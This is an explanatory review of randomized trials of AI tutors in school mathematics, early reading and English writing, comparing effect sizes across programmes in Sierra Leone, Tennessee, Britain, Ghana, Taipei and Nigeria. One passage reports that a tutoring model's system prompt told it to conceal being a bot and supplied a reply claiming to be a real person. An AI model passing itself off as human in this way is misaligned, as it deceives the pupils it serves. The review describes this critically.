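A language model can reply to an error that nobody foresaw. If a pupil working on 52 − 38 types "you can't do 2 take away 8 so I swapped them", the model can respond to that reasoning, perhaps by asking what happens to five tens and two ones if you break up one of the tens. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) contrast this with earlier software, which could only display prepared hints, and put the cost of each extra exchange close to zero.

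The model can handle just part of the tutoring loop. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in which Eedi's existing platform set the questions, marked the answers and identified the likely misconception. The model, LearnLM, wrote only the messages in the chat that followed a mistake, and a human tutor checked each one before the pupil saw it.

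Developers use a system prompt, a set of written instructions that accompanies the conversation, to tell a model how to coach. LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception and the correct solution. It also included the pupil's year group and predicted score, with advice based on them, such as using brief, simple language with a pupil likely to struggle. The instructions called for short messages and one question at a time, and ended with "Do not give the student the answer."

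That last rule addresses the best-known risk, which is that a chatbot that answers every question will do a pupil's homework. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted access to a language model improved practice scores but lowered later exam scores. Developers could leave the solution out of the prompt so that the model has nothing to copy, but the model would then have to solve the problem itself and might get it wrong.

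In the Eedi trial, tutors found only five factual mistakes in the 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted. The conditions favoured accuracy, because the model was given the solution and the questions had definite answers.

The tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts, most often to adjust the pace. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to leave, partly because its prompt allowed it either to return a pupil who had the right answer to the lesson or to "dig deeper" in case the pupil had guessed. A Cognitive Tutor stops at a fixed threshold of 0.95. A developer who uses a language model has to supply a comparable rule or leave the decision to the model.

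The prompt also instructed LearnLM to hide that it was a bot, and included a sample reply reminding rude pupils that they were talking to a real person. The pupils had agreed to take part knowing that their tutors might use AI. The sample reply would have been a lie if a person had not approved every message.

AI tutors also differ in who starts the conversation. A Cognitive Tutor responds to every step, but Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the teaching organisation Khan Academy, originally opened only when a pupil clicked its icon. In January 2026 Khan Academy made it open by default, and later redesigned it to start by itself during practice because pupils had not been seeking its help. Like LearnLM, Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions.

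### How good is a human tutor?

People who build AI tutors often compare them with a famous 1984 claim by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. He reported that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations over ordinary classes, enough to lift an average pupil to the 98th percentile. He challenged researchers to find a method of group teaching that worked as well.

Later trials don't support 2 SD as a general figure. Oreopoulos and Low cite reviews of randomized trials that put the average effect of tutoring programmes at roughly 0.3 SD, which would move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. Bloom relied on short experiments in which two doctoral students tested pupils on material they had just studied. The tutored pupils also had to correct their mistakes and reach a set standard before moving on. Bloom found that this mastery rule produced a gain of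 about 1 SD in ordinary classes without tutors, so a tutor's attention alone did not account for the 2 SD.

An effect of 0.3 SD is still large for a school programme. Field experiments with mathematics practice software generally find between 0.05 and 0.20 SD. But intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil each year. At $3,000 for 0.3 SD, a school pays $1,000 for each 0.1 SD. Software that added 0.1 SD for $30 a pupil would be far better value, but a child who was far behind might still need the human tutor.

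## Do AI tutors teach arithmetic and mathematics?

In most randomized trials so far, pupils with an AI tutor have learned more mathematics than pupils without one, though usually only slightly more. The estimated gains in schools range from under 0.1 to about 0.36 standard deviations, and one kind of chatbot lowered exam scores. The results depend heavily on what the comparison pupils were doing instead, and several trials tested programmes in which the AI was only one part.

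### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over, in 48 classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly assigned some classes in each school to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini model that mostly asks questions instead of giving answers. Those classes were to spend two of their four weekly mathematics periods on it for eight weeks, while the others kept their ordinary lessons.

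In each Guided Learning lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, and pupils then worked in pairs with Gemini on a shared tablet or computer. One pupil typed, starting with prompts the teacher had written, while the other took notes. A class discussion followed, and the teacher summed up the main points.

An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and marked the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 standard deviations (SD) ahead of the others after adjustment for earlier scores, with a 95% interval from 0.027, which is almost no effect, to 0.488. Without the adjustment, the estimate was 0.216 SD, which could be due to chance. Adjusting was reasonable because the Gemini classes had started slightly behind.

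Stronger pupils gained most. Pupils who started one standard deviation (SD) above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while those who started one SD below it gained about 0.06 SD. Grade 8 classes gained about 0.35 SD, but grade 7 classes did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. That loss is uncertain because only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7.

The researchers had planned to report separate results for arithmetic, algebra and other topics, but their test had too few questions on each to show whether the pupils got better at percentages, equations or both.

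The team equates the overall gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is surprisingly high for eight weeks because pupils in those countries usually gain little, only 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year by the same arithmetic.

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI. Teachers in both groups attended the same one-day course, so training doesn't explain it. But the Gemini classes also got devices, pair work, carefully planned lessons and a monitor at each school who charged the tablets and fixed faults, and no group got these without Gemini. Teachers said they had learned new ways to explain fractions and ratios by using Gemini, so some of the benefit may have come from better teaching. Novelty may also have helped, since teachers described children rushing to class, and the final test came too soon to show whether the gain lasted.

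Dropout is a smaller worry. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments in economics, describes dropout as unrelated to treatment, but 93% of the Gemini pupils who sat the first test also sat the last one, compared with 91% of the others. Even if the pupils who dropped out were one standard deviation weaker or stronger than the rest, a difference in dropout of two or three percentage points would change the result by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

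### Two years in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial with pupils who were behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly assigned some grades in each school to use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial sessions. The other grades continued with their usual remedial work.

The programme raised scores by about 0.06 SD per school year over the two years, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year. The two-year estimate has a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.13 and includes pupils who had caught up and left the remedial sessions. For a pupil who attended throughout the second year, Oreopoulos and Low calculate a gain of 0.14 SD, which would be too high if pupils who left kept some of the benefit.

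The schools scheduled a session of 25 to 40 minutes every day, but pupils practised for about 30 minutes a week. Assemblies, tests, staff absences and other activities took up much of the remaining time.

They used the AI tutor even less. The researchers matched messages to exercises for 563 pupils in the second year. Almost all of them (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which he or she made a mistake. What they sent was mostly brief:

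| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a ready-made prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza | 9.3% |

The bare answers aren't necessarily a bad sign, because a tutor that asks questions prompts them. The low overall use matters more. Suppose a conversation with the tutor raises a pupil's chance of fixing a mistake by 20 percentage points. Pupils who talk to it after every mistake would fix 20 more mistakes in every hundred, but pupils who talk to it after 17% of their mistakes would fix only between three and four more.

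Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI. Their Tennessee trial had no group using Khan Academy alone, so the conclusion relies on outside estimates. An hour of practice in the trial raised scores by about 0.0072 SD. In an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, Eames and colleagues estimated 0.0047 SD an hour on average and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. That study compared classrooms that happened to practise for different amounts of time, rather than assigning practice at random. The Tennessee figure has a margin of error of about ±0.008 SD, so Khanmigo may have added nothing or doubled the gain from each hour.

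Among pupils who had the programme, those who chatted more with Khanmigo didn't improve more than others who had mastered the same number of skills. This fits the idea that most of the improvement came from practice, though pupils chose how much to chat and may have differed in other ways.

The test in this trial is also used to choose each pupil's Khan Academy exercises, so practice may have prepared pupils for it unusually well. The researchers plan to add scores from Tennessee's state examination, which should help because that examination has no such link to the software.

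### The same lesson with and without AI

A companion experiment in the same district made the comparison that the Tennessee trial lacked, though only for one class period. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) had more than 6,000 middle-school pupils use Numi, a practice platform that the team had built for research. Every pupil had the same videos, problems and worked solutions, and the team randomly assigned some of them an AI tutor as well. It also randomly chose which pupils had to get three answers right in a row before moving on.

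Pupils without AI saw a worked solution when they got a problem wrong, while those with AI got an interactive walkthrough that opened automatically after the first mistake. In FutureEd's example, 8¼ ÷ 3¾, the tutor encourages the pupil to pick a step to examine. A pupil who had forgotten to convert the mixed numbers to 33/4 and 15/4 could choose that step instead of skimming the whole solution.

Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, the AI raised the chance of a correct answer immediately after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points. Pupils with AI needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer but took almost three minutes longer, so they reached fewer of the later problems before the lesson ended.

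A week later, 40.2% of the AI group and 37.0% of the others correctly answered a new question on the first exercise they had practised. If the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5% of the time. The two groups did equally well on a similar question from a topic they hadn't practised, which is what we would expect if the AI had improved the practice. Pupils who were free to move on whenever they liked gained essentially nothing from the AI.

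Without AI, the three-in-a-row rule increased the share of pupils who got three consecutive answers right by 29 percentage points, but pupils taught under the rule did no better a week later. Some may have got three right by guessing or by getting used to one type of question. Others may have understood the method and then forgotten it. Bayesian knowledge tracing may have the same weakness, because under common settings it also counts three correct answers in a row as mastery.

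The experiment covered one lesson and asked a single later question on each exercise, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a year of use. It may also understate the benefit, because heavy traffic slowed the website early in the week, and delays disrupt a conversation more than they disrupt reading a page of worked solutions.

### AI drafts and human tutors in Britain

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial that compared AI with a human tutor among 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, Eedi's platform offered a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which Google's LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor checked them.

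| Help after the mistake | Same question right on second try | First question of the next unit right |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human check | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Tutoring helped pupils far more with the question they were working on than with the next topic. Human tutors outperformed hints by 26 percentage points on the second try but by only 4.5 points in the next unit. A company that measured only the second try would greatly overstate how much its tutor taught.

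Pupils tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 points better in the next unit than those taught by human tutors, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so LearnLM may have been no better. The trial also can't show how LearnLM would do alone, because tutors edited some of its messages before pupils saw them. A tutor who starts from a good draft may teach better than either the tutor or the model alone. The next unit usually followed soon after the chat, and the pupils took no independent examination.

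Eedi and Google have since begun a larger trial. Eedi's *Launched* describes a trial of 1,525 pupils at ten schools, who take a standardised mathematics test after twelve weeks of use. The trial compares practice questions and videos, a human tutor, and two versions of the AI tutor, one of which also receives information about the pupil. Eedi expected to share results in summer 2026, but none appear to be public yet. A human tutor again checks every AI message, so this trial won't test an unsupervised AI tutor either.

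*StudentBench* (2026) tested AI tutors without that kind of supervision on 2,383 people studying for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. After a one-hour session, the AI and human groups had made equivalent gains. However, the researchers counted any difference within ±0.25 SD as equivalent, and a difference of 0.25 SD would be as large as the whole effect in Sierra Leone.

### Rori and the Taipei programming course

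Rori is a mathematics tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp, a messaging service. Oreopoulos and Low report that Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested it at eleven schools in Ghana and found a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations from two sessions a week. The sessions supplemented ordinary teaching, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time pupils spent on mathematics rather than from the tutor itself.

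People also cite a gain of 0.15 SD from problems chosen by AI as evidence for AI tutoring, but that figure comes from a programming course. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, studied a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same chatbot. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem for half of the students, while the other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

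Beginners' programs rarely run correctly the first time, so ordinary knowledge tracing, which uses only right and wrong answers, would have estimated that these students never learned anything. The researchers therefore used a language model to count each student's serious attempts and rate the student's questions to the chatbot. The algorithm used these measures to estimate mastery on a continuous scale, then simulated many possible sequences of problems and gave the student the first problem of the best one.

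The 770 students in the analysis took a written exam without digital devices, and those whose problems had been chosen by the algorithm scored 0.15 SD higher on average. Beginners gained about 0.22 SD, while students with some experience gained almost nothing, the reverse of the pattern in Sierra Leone. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, and the benefit appears to have come from the extra time and effort students put into each one.

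Chung and colleagues translate 0.15 SD into six to nine months of schooling by assuming that pupils in a system like Taiwan's gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. The conversion used in the Sierra Leone trial would turn the same 0.15 SD into about eight to twelve months, so figures in months of schooling shouldn't be compared between trials.

Both groups had the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much the chatbot helped. It also doesn't show that the method would work for fractions. The method should be easier to apply to arithmetic, where there are plenty of problems at every level of difficulty, but a separate trial would have to test this.

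### When help lowers scores

The clearest evidence of harm comes from high-school mathematics. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave one group of students open access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 during practice. A second group used a version instructed to guide them without solving problems for them, and a third had no AI.

The website Live in the Future reports that the experiment lasted four 90-minute sessions. Open access to AI raised practice scores by 48%, and the guarded version raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, the open-access group scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. If students without AI averaged 60 marks, for example, those with open access would have averaged about 50.

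The likely reason is that students let GPT-4 do the work. A student who pastes in an equation and copies the solution gets the practice problem right but hasn't practised solving equations.

The guarded version avoided the harm and more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better in the exam than students without AI, so practice scores are poor evidence that a tutor works. It is unclear why these students did no better. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that they may have lost interest once they realised that the tutor wouldn't give them answers.

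AI tools designed for a particular course can do better. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59, when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Students couldn't use AI on the exams, most of which were supervised and on paper, so the gain doesn't come from help during the test. Because the trial studied university students, it is weak evidence about whether a child will learn fractions.

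### Why do the results differ?

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) averages 14 studies and finds a gain of 0.19 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Some programmes do much better than that and others much worse, and a school choosing a tutor needs to know why.

| Trial | What the AI group had | What the comparison group had | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Rori, twice a week | Ordinary teaching without Rori | +0.36 SD |
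| Sierra Leone, 8 weeks | Teacher-led lessons with Gemini | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Britain, 7 weeks | LearnLM chats with a human check | Prewritten hints | +10 points (about 0.20 SD) |
| Britain, 7 weeks | LearnLM chats with a human check | Chats with a human tutor | +5.5 points (about 0.11 SD) |
| Tennessee, 2 years | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Usual remedial work, often with other software | +0.06 SD a year |
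| Numi, one lesson | Practice with an AI tutor and the three-in-a-row rule | The same practice and rule without AI | +3 points (about 0.06 SD) |
| Bastani, guarded version | GPT-4 with instructions to guide | Practice without AI | No clear difference |
| Bastani, open version | Unrestricted GPT-4 | Practice without AI | −17% |
| Taipei, 5 months (Python) | Chatbot and AI-chosen problems | Same chatbot, fixed problems | +0.15 SD |

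The conversions from percentage points to standard deviations are rough. They rely on single questions, which are noisy measures, so a full test of the same learning would probably show a larger effect.

Hours of use explain only part of the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. Gemini classes in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with the AI, while Tennessee pupils averaged 5.7 hours of practice in the first year and 10.8 in the second. At Tennessee's rate of 0.0072 SD an hour, 15 hours would have produced about 0.11 SD, less than half of the gain in Sierra Leone. Neither programme added much mathematics time overall, because the software replaced other mathematics work. In Ghana the sessions were extra, which may be one reason for the larger gain there.

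The programmes differed in who started the conversation with the AI. In Tennessee, the pupil usually had to ask for help. In the British trial and on Numi, help arrived after the pupil made a mistake, and in Sierra Leone the teacher set aside time for the AI and wrote the first prompts. Pupils in the last three programmes used the AI more regularly than those in Tennessee, and all three programmes showed signs of a benefit.

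But showing pupils a chat window isn't enough. After Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Numi's tutor, by contrast, took pupils through the problem they had just got wrong, and under the three-in-a-row rule they then had to solve another one by themselves. The rule seems to have mattered, since the AI made almost no difference without it.

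None of the trials in the table varied only who started the conversation, so the effect of that difference remains a plausible guess. *Bridging the Gap*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, may give better evidence. It will run from September 2026 to June 2027 with middle-school pupils from low-income families. The AI will open a dialogue after a wrong answer, and a human tutor will join when a pupil asks. Teachers in the programme will also get emails with advice, so this trial too will test several measures together.

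Of the possible explanations, differences in what the comparison group received fit the school trials best. Gains were largest in Ghana and Sierra Leone, where AI tutoring was compared with ordinary teaching, and smaller where it was compared with human tutors or good software. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools already used some kind of mathematics software in the comparison sessions. On Numi, the comparison group had everything except the AI, which added about 0.06 standard deviations. Oreopoulos and Low note that older mathematics software also produced larger gains where it replaced especially weak teaching.

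If this is right, the same AI tutor could help a school with few qualified teachers several times as much as one that already has good practice software. Governments therefore shouldn't use the result from either Sierra Leone or Tennessee to predict how much a tutor would help in the other.

Chance could also explain some of the spread. The estimates for Sierra Leone and Tennessee differ by about 0.20 SD, but the margin of error on that difference is about ±0.24 SD. More classes in Sierra Leone would have narrowed the margin of error.

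Eedi's own platform is a partial exception to the pattern. Eedi reports that pupils who used it for two years finished 0.30 SD ahead of a comparison group, although most of the comparison schools already had another mathematics platform. The benefit took a year to appear, and Eedi acknowledges that a six-month study would have found no measurable effect. A second trial found a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. Most of the AI trials in the table lasted less than six months, so some may have ended too early to detect a benefit that builds slowly, or to measure whether an early one fades.

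## Do AI tutors teach reading and writing?

AI tutors have helped young children recognise more printed words, but there is weaker evidence that they help children understand more of what they read. In two recent randomized trials, pupils barely used the tutor. AI feedback can improve a pupil's current draft, but there is less evidence that the pupil later writes better without it.

### From Project LISTEN to Amira

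Children learning to read need to practise aloud with someone who notices their mistakes, but a teacher with two dozen pupils can't listen to each for long. In the 1990s researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began Project LISTEN, an attempt to have a computer listen instead. Their program, the Reading Tutor, displayed a story and used speech recognition to follow along as a child read it aloud. If the child got stuck, skipped a word, misread one or asked for help, the program gave a spoken or visual hint.

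*Teaching Kids To Read With Speech Recognition Technology* (Burleigh and Burns, 2025) lists several newer products of this kind, including Microsoft's Reading Coach and Amira Learning's Amira. *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that Amira Learning had statewide contracts in ten US states by November 2025.

All of these programs have to compare what a child said with what is on the page. *KIRA* (Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues, 2026) describes how one system does this when it tests early reading. A speech model transcribes the recording. The program then finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the passage and the transcript, and marks those words correct. It counts any other word in the passage as skipped and any other word in the transcript as extra. If a skipped word and an extra word fall side by side, it treats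 the pair as one misreading.

If a child reads "The cat sat on the mat" as "The cat sit on mat", the program counts four words as correct, marks "sat" as misread and marks the second "the" as skipped. If the child took four seconds, the score is 60 words read correctly per minute, a common measure of fluency. A tutor can respond to a low score by choosing an easier passage, and it can use the misread words to build the next exercise.

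### Children's voices, accents and single sounds

Most speech models learn from recordings of adults. Children have shorter vocal tracts, so their vowels have a different pattern of frequencies, and they pause and invent words more often. Classrooms are also noisy. More recordings of children would help, but they are hard to collect and share because a voice can identify a child (Henkel, Burleigh and colleagues, *ASR In Literacy*, 2026).

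Dong and colleagues tested several speech recognition models on about 3,000 recordings of children. Whisper, a widely used model from OpenAI, had an error rate of 38%. The best model started at 13.9%, and training it on other recordings of children reduced this to 8.8%. That is still about nine errors per 100 words. If a child misreads five of those words, the software may make more mistakes than the child, and the child may have to repeat words they read correctly.

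An accent can cause the same problem. A child who reads "car" without pronouncing the *r* has read the word correctly, but the sounds differ from those in an American dictionary. In KIRA's test of single words, 165 of the 170 words have only one accepted pronunciation, while Burleigh and Burns count more than 160 dialects of English.

General speech models can also hide a child's mistakes. Their developers train them on tidy transcripts, so they learn to produce the sentence a speaker probably intended. When a child reads "sat" as "sit", the model may write "sat" because it fits the sentence. Henkel and colleagues call this useful in dictation but disqualifying in a reading test, where the teacher needs to see the mistakes.

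Single sounds are even harder for the software to recognize. When a beginner sounds out *c-a-t*, there is no sentence to provide context, and letters are an unreliable guide because *c* sounds different in "cat" and "city". Dong and colleagues reduced the error rate for single sounds from 42% to 23%. If the remaining errors were spread evenly, the program would get all three sounds in "cat" right less than half the time. To limit false alarms, it ignores a word when it recognizes some but fewer than 60% of the sounds, so it also misses some real mistakes.

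### What did the Reading Tutor teach?

What Works Clearinghouse's *Computer-Guided Oral Reading versus Independent Practice* (2026), a US government review, examines Mostow, Nelson-Taylor and Beck's randomized trial of the Reading Tutor, published in 2013. The results cover 178 pupils in grades 1 to 4 at two schools in an affluent suburb. One group used the Reading Tutor in sessions of about 20 minutes, for an average of 19 hours over seven months. The other group spent that time reading books silently in class.

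| Skill | Reading Tutor, average score | Silent reading, average score | Larger than chance would usually produce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising printed words | 468.9 | 439.2 | Yes |
| Sounding out made-up words | 486.7 | 487.3 | No |
| Blending sounds into words | 15.7 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Spelling | 11.9 | 11.0 | Yes |
| Comprehension | 482.2 | 479.7 | No |
| Fluency when reading aloud | 62.8 | 58.2 | No |

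The Reading Tutor gave no advantage in reading made-up words such as "plim", which show whether children can work out a word they have never seen. An earlier study, *Evaluation of an automated Reading Tutor that listens* (Mostow, Aist and colleagues, 2003), had found the same weakness when it compared the Reading Tutor with human tutors. It followed 131 second- and third-graders for a year. Of these, 58 used the Reading Tutor, 34 had daily one-to-one sessions with certified teachers, and 39 had ordinary lessons. Sounding out made-up words was the only skill in which the children with human tutors made significantly larger gains than the Reading Tutor group.

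The human tutors used the same stories as the software, so the stories don't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that a teacher can hear a child guess a word from its first letter, whereas the software was poor at judging single sounds. The human tutors may also have been better on the other tests, by an amount the study was too small to detect. With groups of 58 and 34, the margin of error is about ±0.4 standard deviations before adjusting for earlier scores.

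### When pupils don't log on

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials of an unnamed AI reading platform. All the pupils were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some used the platform alone for the full half hour. Others worked in groups of two to five with a human tutor, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. These groups spent ten minutes on a check-in, 15 on the platform and the last few discussing how the session had gone. The tutors were programme staff in the after-school trial and older pupils in the school-day trial.

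| | After-school trial | School-day trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 174 | 181 |
| Share of pupils working alone who ever logged on | 61% | 53% |
| Average use by pupils working alone | 2.2 minutes a week | 5.2 minutes a week |
| Extra use with a human tutor | 1.0 minute a week | 4.4 minutes a week |
| Effect of the human tutor on reading scores | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

The paper's detailed results show that the average of 2 to 5 minutes includes pupils who never logged on, although its summary describes it as the average for pupils who used the platform. Those who logged on at least once averaged about 4 minutes a week in one trial and 10 in the other. In the weeks when they used the platform, they spent 13 and 26 minutes on it, respectively.

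Pupils with human tutors read 71% more stories in one trial and 80% more in the other, even though their sessions left only half as much time for the platform. But pupils used the platform so little that the increase came to about 22 minutes over the whole after-school programme and 98 minutes over the school-day one. The company behind the platform says pupils need at least 30 minutes every week to benefit. The estimated effects on reading scores were small and negative, and could easily be due to chance.

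These trials don't show whether the platform teaches reading, because both groups had it and neither used it much. Robinson told the news site Chalkbeat that use never came close to the amount needed to test this. The trials do show that a timetabled session doesn't guarantee practice. Pupils in Tennessee likewise seldom wrote to their mathematics tutor. Among pupils working alone, the stronger readers were more likely to log on, so a school that simply buys such a platform may widen the gap between stronger and weaker readers that it hoped to narrow.

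### The Amira studies

Studies of Amira in Louisiana and Texas report gains, but neither assigned the tutor at random. Both used matched comparisons, pairing each pupil who used the tutor with a similar pupil who didn't. Researchers can match pupils only on what the records contain, such as earlier scores, sex and family income. If well-organised teachers are more likely to adopt a new tutor, their pupils may learn more for reasons that have nothing to do with it, a problem that random assignment avoids.

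Jeans (2025), in *Using Amira to Increase Performance on DIBELS Reading Outcomes*, studied more than 15,000 pupils in a large Texas district. By the end of the year, kindergartners who used Amira were 0.26 SD ahead of matched pupils on a standard test of early reading, but first-graders were only 0.06 SD ahead.

The district was also reforming some of its schools, with extra coaching for teachers and more central support for lessons. About 78% of the kindergartners who used Amira attended these schools, compared with 21% of their matches. If the reform alone had raised kindergarten scores by 0.2 SD, the Amira group would have scored 0.11 SD higher even if Amira had no effect. The reform probably doesn't explain the whole 0.26 SD difference, because the first-grade groups were just as unbalanced and their scores differed far less. Jeans found that school type didn't significantly predict scores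 and left it out of the final calculation.

Shah, Scanlan and Wall (2025), in *Amira Learning® in Louisiana Public schools*, matched 39,542 Amira users with the same number of non-users. Users were ahead by 0.11 SD in kindergarten, 0.10 SD in first grade and 0.08 SD in second grade. A child who spent one minute on Amira could count as a user, and the average kindergartner spent about four hours on it in the year. Kindergartners in the top third by usage were 0.21 SD ahead of non-users, but this gap may partly reflect attendance, because children who rarely miss school would use Amira more and would also learn more even without it.

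What Works Clearinghouse's *Amira Learning® in Louisiana Public Schools* (2026) rates the Louisiana study as meeting the US government's research standards only "with reservations" because it wasn't randomized. The review lists average spring scores of 433.0 for kindergartners who used Amira and 433.8 for the others, whereas Shah and colleagues' adjusted averages put the users six points ahead. The groups had started almost level, so it is unclear why the figures differ so much.

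Amira Learning published the Texas study and paid the research company Instructure for the Louisiana one. The company had an interest in favourable results, though that doesn't make them wrong. Boston University (2026) has chosen Amira for an independent randomized trial, which should give much better evidence.

Dysolve is a program that creates language games for struggling readers as they play. May and Van Horne (2025) tested it with the weakest readers in grades 3 to 8 in *Results from a Randomized Trial of the Dysolve Program*, and Schwartz reports that it raised reading scores. Its games target how pupils process the sounds of language, so the result is little evidence of whether tutors that correct a child reading a story aloud are effective.

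### The Colombian trial of Reading Coach

Rozo (2026), in *Can AI Tutors Teach Struggling Readers?*, registered a trial that should isolate the value of automated feedback. It covers about 845 secondary pupils in 31 classes in Barranquilla, Colombia, and is due to end in January 2027. Every class gets the same remedial course of 48 one-hour sessions. In half the classes, pupils do their timed readings with Microsoft's Reading Coach, which scores their speed and accuracy and creates practice from the words they misread. In the rest, pupils read to a partner, who times them and comments on their reading.

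Because the lessons and the hours are the same, a clear difference in fluency or comprehension would show whether feedback from software is better or worse than feedback from another pupil. The comparison is demanding for the software because even an untrained partner can notice a skipped line. The trial may still miss a small effect, partly because it has only 31 classes and pupils use Reading Coach for a small part of the course. The plan includes three timed readings and a fluency check in each of eight units, which makes 32 one-minute readings plus the practice that follows them. The trial also won't show whether the software can teach five-year-olds, because these pupils can already decode words and need to become faster.

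### English lessons with a chatbot in Nigeria

Older pupils can type to an AI tutor, which avoids the problems of speech recognition. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) describe a World Bank trial of this kind of tutoring at nine schools in Benin City, Nigeria. The pupils, typically aged 15, used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They had twelve 90-minute sessions after school over six weeks in June and July 2024. Each pair of pupils shared a computer and started with a prompt from the teacher, who then walked around the room to keep them on task.

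The researchers randomly chose participants from pupils who had volunteered. On the final test, the Copilot group scored 0.24 SD higher in English, the main subject, with a margin of error of ±0.13 SD. The most often quoted figure, 0.31 SD, is for the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills. The group also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's own English exam, which is a useful check because the researchers didn't write it and it covered much more than the twelve sessions.

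The other volunteers got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Copilot from the effect of up to 18 more hours of English with a teacher present. De Simone and colleagues think the extra time is unlikely to explain the whole result, since human tutoring in large groups usually has little effect. A third group with the same sessions but no chatbot would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

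Many pupils also missed the final test. Of those assigned to Copilot, 64% took the test, compared with 50% of the others. The gain remained under a strict check that in effect removes enough of the Copilot group's best scorers to equalise the two groups' test-taking rates. The result depends more heavily on one large school, without which the overall gain falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. De Simone and colleagues attribute this fall to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample mainly widens the margin of error and doesn't by itself push the estimate towards zero.

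In their review of *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis and reproduced every result. This makes a calculation error unlikely but can't fix a weakness in the study's design.

The programme cost about $48 per pupil, or roughly $20 for each 0.1 SD gain in English. De Simone and colleagues also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full school year, assuming every session adds as much as the one before. The upper figure exceeds the 2 SD gain Bloom reported for human tutors, so it is a poor basis for a school's plans.

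### How AI marks an essay

The Nigerian pupils answered multiple-choice questions, which can show that pupils recognise good English but not that they can write it. Developers of automatic essay-marking programs usually start with a large set of essays that teachers have already scored. The program finds features that go with high marks, such as varied vocabulary, clear links between paragraphs and length, and uses them to predict the mark a teacher would give a new essay. It may not check facts, so a fluent essay full of false claims could score well.

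A language model can also comment on essays. The developer gives it the essay, the question and the marking criteria, with instructions on tone and length. EdSurge's *Can AI Help Teachers With Grading?* (2023) describes a platform that immediately gave each essay a score from 1 to 4 for its claim, evidence, organisation and language, with comments on each. If a pupil argues that school should start later "because everyone is tired", the comment on evidence might ask how the pupil knows.

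Early AI comments on student writing were worse than a good teacher's. *Comparing the quality of human and ChatGPT feedback of students’ writing* compared 200 pieces of human feedback with 200 from ChatGPT on the same school essays. Raters judged the feedback on accuracy, clear directions, supportive tone and attention to the most important problems, and they generally preferred the human feedback. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

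### A better draft or a better writer?

Good comments don't necessarily teach a pupil to write. If a model suggests a stronger opening sentence and the pupil pastes it in, that draft improves, but the pupil's next essay may still open weakly. Bastani and colleagues saw the same pattern in mathematics when students had open access to GPT-4. The best test is therefore a new essay, written without AI some weeks later and marked by someone who doesn't know which pupils had the tool.

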